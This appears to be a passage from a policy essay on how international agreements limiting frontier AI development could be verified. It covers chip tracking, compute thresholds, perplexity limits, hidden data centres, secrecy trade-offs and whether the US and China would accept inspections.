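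False alarms are a problem here too. If an honest segment fails its check once in a thousand times, 300 checks have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Cankaya points out that a failed check does not show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, so a violator could blame a fault and a suspicious government could treat a fault as a violation. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive follow-up checks that ends in a clear finding.

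### More technology or more access

Baker returned to the subject with a larger team. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- network recorders
- sensors that measure such things as power use, combined with recomputation
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

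They treat satellite images as a supplement. They make a stronger claim than Wasil and colleagues, because they think each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. The layers are "largely independent", so a violator would have to defeat all six.

The layers are probably less independent than that suggests. Recorders and sensors need guards to prevent tampering, as well as a trusted place to analyse the results. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both fail if the few people who know about a violation stay loyal. Devices attached to declared chips can't record anything at an undeclared site, so the verifier would depend on chip tracking and human sources there. The six layers therefore offer the most protection inside declared data centres. Baker and colleagues expect violators to be able to get around the chip features, recorders and sensors until research has advanced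 substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) agrees that most of the technology is not ready, but argues that physical access can often take its place. Inspectors can count existing chips, install cameras and make sure that no chips leave, and none of this requires special chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips this way than search for secret data centres.

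They also suggest a way to prevent large training runs without reading anyone's code. Inspectors would divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Serving customers requires little traffic between groups, because questions and answers are short texts. But in ordinary large-scale training, the chips must share their corrections to the model after every step, which amounts to about 200 gigabytes for a model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each. Inspectors could check the cables without examining the chips, though newer training methods that need less communication weaken this approach.

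The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) relies most on access. It would gather AI chips in monitored facilities and switch them off wherever inspectors could not verify their use. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown a reliable last resort, because once the chips are in controlled facilities, each facility's operator can cut the power to all its chips from a single point.

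Access can therefore substitute for technology, but governments' willingness to grant it depends on the rule being checked. Governments that feared a catastrophe might switch off data centres to enforce a halt, but they would be very unlikely to do so to check a declaration rule, which is supposed to let development continue. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political support, and the end of inspections under New START shows that such support can disappear. Recorders and on-chip mechanisms would require fewer foreigners on site, so states might be willing to accept them for longer.

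### What is ready

Ansari reviewed 20 hardware-related mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for a treaty are the least mature. Physical inspections, rough power monitoring and the records that cloud companies keep for billing are usable now. Software that classifies computing jobs from signs such as power and network use has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool it. Location tracking by signal timing needs engineering rather than basic research, and would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to an estimate Ansari cites. Tamper-resistant counting of a chip's operations and proof of how a model was trained still need research. According to another estimate, full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use, making five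 and a half to eight years in total. Ansari based the ratings on published work, not new tests.

Equipment added to existing chips could arrive sooner, and two companies are working on pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is combining network recorders with the *DiFR* method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing plans to fit its devices to two servers, with 16 H100s in total, at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The pilot will test claims about where the chips are, how their operator is using them and which model they are running. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and failures will be published along with successes.

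Neither company's announcement contains results. Lucid Computing has set an 18-month timeline and says that its pilot is "not a treaty-grade verification stack", because nobody has worked out how to expand such a system from two servers to 100,000 chips. The example run would use 2,000 times as many chips as the pilot. Lucid also cites a review by Amodo, which found good progress on the methods for checking computations but not on securing the machines, installing the recorders reliably or guarding the site. Outsiders had not begun trying to defeat recomputation.

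AI companies could open themselves to scrutiny without waiting for new hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. They would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators who are always present could notice software changes that visiting inspectors would miss, which addresses the main weakness of developer inspections. But Anthropic made this commitment alone, and the Chinese government has little reason to trust evaluators invited in by an American company. The arrangement would support an international agreement only if other states could choose some of the evaluators or check their work.

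Researchers from China and the West have begun to discuss how the United States and China could verify an agreement in ways both might trust. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools that both would accept. Neither is likely to accept equipment that only the other has examined. According to the paper, which does not commit either government, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry.

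## The case that violations would escape, and the evidence on it

Sceptics accept that inspectors could check a great deal, but they expect violators to work where the checks are weakest. The system would then catch careless companies and minor breaches but miss the secret project that could decide a rivalry between states. States that kept the agreement would be worse off than if nobody had signed it.

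The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US think tank, considers it a mistake to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It sees AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest as one over industrial inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that states are investing so heavily in AI because it could greatly amplify their power, a prospect that would also tempt them to cheat.

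Even Anthropic, which wants a verified slowdown, wrote in June 2026 that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes these warnings and adds an obstacle that Anthropic did not mention, China's likely refusal to take part.

Sceptics argue that a violator needs fewer chips each year, that millions of chips already exist, and that no state will open its best laboratories to a rival. The state most likely to win the AI race also has the least reason to sign. These fears have some basis, since the IAEA failed to find secret nuclear sites in four countries.

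### Whether compute is still the right thing to count

Counting compute works only if dangerous models need large training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability about sixfold a year. Epoch AI makes such estimates by comparing the trend in capabilities with the compute each model took, and working out statistically how much of the improvement came from better software.

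In the earlier example, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days took 32,000 H100s. If the sixfold trend continues, a violator could match the resulting model with far fewer chips. The last column of the table is based on Koopmanschap and Barten's description of cooling equipment at different sizes.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | H100s for 90 days | Power | Visible cooling equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
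| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 45 MW | Rows of cooling towers or large chillers |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,300 | 7.5 MW | Perhaps some cooling towers |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.2 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | 0.2 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units |

This makes a cap hard to set. If negotiators leave it at 10^26 FLOP, the 900-chip run is legal, and everyone can keep building more capable models within the limit. If they lower it each year to hold capability steady, a forbidden run soon becomes small enough to hide.

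The first problem seems to have arisen already. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The sample cap would have allowed all of those. Kaplan also said that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high, so an efficiency estimate based on those figures would probably be too low.

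In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called this really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest may have taken more compute. Nesov guesses that one of them took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and would still need about 10^26 with the latest methods.

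The trend may also help a small violator less than the table implies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites work showing that several of the most important algorithmic advances help by different amounts at small and large scales, so an average gain measured on large models may not carry over to a 900-chip run.

One reply is to set much lower thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring above 10^22. It estimates that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The proposal would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 H100s deliver 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second and would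 need about five years to reach 10^24.

After two years of sixfold gains, however, the same 16 chips could match that result in about 50 days. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. Their limits would also stop most frontier development, so they suit only governments that want to halt it. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison includes other proposals that would ban training runs only above 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

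Research is harder to monitor than training. Scher reports that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, and that a legal ban might cut the total effort to 1–10% of its former level, though Scher calls this last figure speculative.

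Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research. Intelligence agencies would look for secret projects, and whistleblowers could report them. At declared companies, AI systems could screen code for forbidden work and report only suspected violations. Resident inspectors could also watch daily operations, as American nuclear regulators have done at power plants since 1978. Inspectors could review the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods, which would prevent a state from using a better algorithm it had developed in secret on its largest, monitored clusters.

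Verification gets harder if AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would then need chips but few people who might reveal it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem and is unsure how easy verification would be. Some of the methods could also be used for political repression, since they involve searching and monitoring scientists.

Limiting the compute that companies use for research would require less surveillance of people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by an organisation that evaluates AI models, attributed 80% of a recent speed-up in the company's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts that share below half, because Anthropic would also have expanded its research compute. He uses a model in which

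software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

With labour unchanged, halving research compute slows progress by 27%, and cutting it by 90% slows progress by 65%. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A limit on research compute would need a way to tell experiments from customer work inside declared data centres. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how the company divides its compute, but a rival state would have to be able to check the figures.

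A different approach is to limit capability directly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where the model gave the token that actually came next a probability pᵢ each time,

log-perplexity = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers would promise not to pass a perplexity limit until they had reached a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes one reaction that perplexity is a much better guide than compute alone, because so much recent progress comes from efficiency.

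Comparing companies takes some care because their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does. If one model splits a text into 1,000 tokens and another into 1,300, and their total prediction error is the same, the second has a 23% lower log-perplexity per token. Dividing the total error by characters instead of tokens would solve this.

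Kaplan raises three objections that are harder to fix. Perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, developers could easily game it, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that perplexity does not measure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. To catch subtler tricks, auditors would have to read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to accumulate unused algorithmic improvements, which would let a violator catch up quickly. They still favour the limit as one part of a larger set of measures.

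The main weakness of any capability limit in an international agreement is that the verifier needs the model to test it. Tests cannot reveal a secret model, and even tests of known models are becoming less dependable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Capability measures can help set a compute threshold, but they can't replace the search for chips.

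Independent teams could test how long compute thresholds will remain useful by trying each year to reproduce a fixed set of dangerous capabilities with as little compute as possible. If the minimum fell sixfold a year even for small teams, a cap on individual training runs would soon stop being useful. If it levelled off above a few thousand chips, the sceptics' argument would be much weaker.

### Whether violators can hide chips

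Smuggling gives some idea of what determined buyers can obtain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, despite American export controls. Its middle estimate was 140,000, more than four times the number needed in the original example. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also lists legal and semi-legal ways around the controls, including renting chips abroad.

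Chip smuggling is only partial evidence about how an agreement would fare. American export controls have to work without the Chinese government's help, and smuggled chips may end up with many separate buyers instead of in one secret data centre. Under an agreement, the Chinese government would have promised to report such chips. That would remove much of the problem if the violators were private smugglers, but none of it if the government itself were violating the agreement.

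A state might not need to smuggle chips, because so many already exist. Epoch AI has not traced 4.5 million frontier AI chips to a particular company, and it attributes about 1.1 million of those to China. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the 4.5 million and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster, which would be 31 times the size of the original example and more than a thousand times the size of a 900-chip site.

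Watching only the leading developers would not be enough either. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest belongs to cloud companies, other businesses and governments, and a state could requisition some of it.

Location checks could narrow the gap, although they work best on chips whose owners cooperate. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates which country a chip is in from the delay in its signals. A smuggler would not install it. Even a compulsory check would locate only chips that respond. If 1% of 20 million chips stopped responding because they had broken or their owners had switched them off, the verifier would have 200,000 to account for, enough to hide the chips in the original example six times over. Owners would need to hand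 in broken chips or let inspectors see them.

Koopmanschap and Barten are more hopeful about tracking new chips from the factory, which they expect to work however low the threshold is. The hidden stock would then gradually wear out. Finding that stock, however, stops working as thresholds fall. They cite *Compute at Scale*, in which Pilz and Heim (2023) estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use as much electricity as the smallest of these.

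The satellite test described earlier missed every site below 10 megawatts, though intelligence agencies may do better. Governments could learn more from a trial in which one team hides a working site of about 1,000 chips and another has to find it. Chip makers could also compare their sales records with what owners hold, which would show whether poor bookkeeping explains most of the million missing chips.

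### Whether checking reveals too much

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) offers a general explanation for why states fail to agree even when an arms race costs both dearly. A state must be open enough for its rival to see that it is complying, but this openness may also show the rival where to attack. An agreement is possible only if the rival can be assured with no more transparency than the inspected state can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after the Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

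In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI. Missile silos stand apart from civilian life, so a verifier can count them without seeing much else. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may expose commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. AI data centres fall in between, because they are large and visible but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and spies. An inspector who checks a training run may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its compute and which sites its military relies on.

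Something similar has already happened, though no rival state was involved. When METR assessed Anthropic's research, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. This suggests that companies may show outsiders sensitive evidence if the companies control what is released.

Even with better instruments, governments have to decide how much access is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Inspectors would have visited suspicious sites because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Suppose that 50 tremors a year looked suspicious and one was a secret test. If inspectors chose sites at random, three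 visits would have a 6% chance of including the test, and seven would have a 14% chance. These figures are invented, but they show why the choice between the two offers could not be made on scientific grounds alone. Each government also had to decide how much doubt it could accept. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

Daley's central claim is that solving one verification problem can worsen another. A state that fears espionage restricts what inspectors see. Opponents in the other country use the resulting doubt about its compliance to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of espionage. AI speeds up this cycle because software that finds violations in the data can also find secrets in it, including in old records a rival has kept.

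The best answer so far is to design checks that disclose only a narrow claim. For example, if the guarded computer in Cankaya's proposal answers only yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit of information. A thousand checks a day for a year would then disclose at most about 46 kilobytes, which is far too little to steal a model with 100 billion parameters, since that takes up some 200 gigabytes.

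A few leaked bits can still matter if they show when a laboratory starts its largest runs or how often its chips fail. Daley cites work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but nobody has shown that the approach would protect secrets from a state that combines the answers with satellite images and hiring records. Each side could test this by giving its own analysts everything that a proposed check would disclose, along with what a rival could learn elsewhere, and seeing which secrets they can infer.

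Researchers at Uppsala University conclude from the arms control record that states would accept additional light checks more readily than more intrusive ones. Light checks suit declaration rules fairly well. A strict cap would need stronger proof of what the chips were doing, so it depends much more on whether narrow checks work.

### Whether states would want it, and in time

McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, doubts that China would make or keep a serious commitment. He recalls that when the two governments met in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about export controls. He thinks China is about eight months behind the United States and wants to catch up. He recommends tightening export controls until the gap is 18 to 24 months, at which point China might value limits on American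 AI.

McGuire's case is much stronger on motives than on detection. He says that any agreement today would be "impossible to verify", but he does not examine any verification methods. The claim is also hard to reconcile with his own plan, because he expects that a weaker China would comply for fear that superior American AI would detect its violations.

Daley agrees that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. Suppose a state gains G if a violation succeeds and loses L if others catch it in time, which happens with probability p. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p)G > pL, so deterring it requires

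p > G / (G + L).

If the gain equals the loss, a detection rate just above 50% is enough. If the gain is ten times the loss, the rate must exceed 91%, and if it is a hundred times the loss, 99%. Better verification raises the detection rate, but the gain depends on what leaders believe about AI. A government that expects a lasting and decisive lead will be very hard to deter and has little reason to sign an agreement.

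Daley therefore considers a more modest bargain, in which each side declares its large training runs in advance and accepts monitoring of them. Both could keep developing AI but would face fewer surprises, which could appeal to them if neither was sure that a small lead would last. This bargain closely resembles the declaration rule and is more plausible than a cap.

Time may be the harder constraint. Daley notes that scientists spent two decades developing the test-ban treaty's verification methods. One estimate cited earlier put full on-chip mechanisms at least five and a half years away. If compute needs fell sixfold a year for that long, the number of chips needed in the example would fall from 32,000 to two. The trend may not last that long, but waiting for a new generation of chips still looks like a poor plan.

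Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement does not exist. They want a draft and the means of verification ready in case a crisis creates it, because AI chips may spread and their supply may become less concentrated in the meantime. They propose building the agreement in stages. They also think it has to include more countries than the United States and China, since a pact between those two alone might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

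Preparation has some value even if no agreement follows. Better ways to trace chips would also help McGuire's export controls, and companies could use secure activity logs to show their own governments that they follow domestic rules. The sceptics reasonably worry that governments may treat the technical work as a substitute for a decision. A small trial would test governments' intentions at little cost. The United States and China could each open one ordinary commercial data centre to the other's equipment for a few months. If they refused even that, better sensors would probably not persuade them to accept verification.
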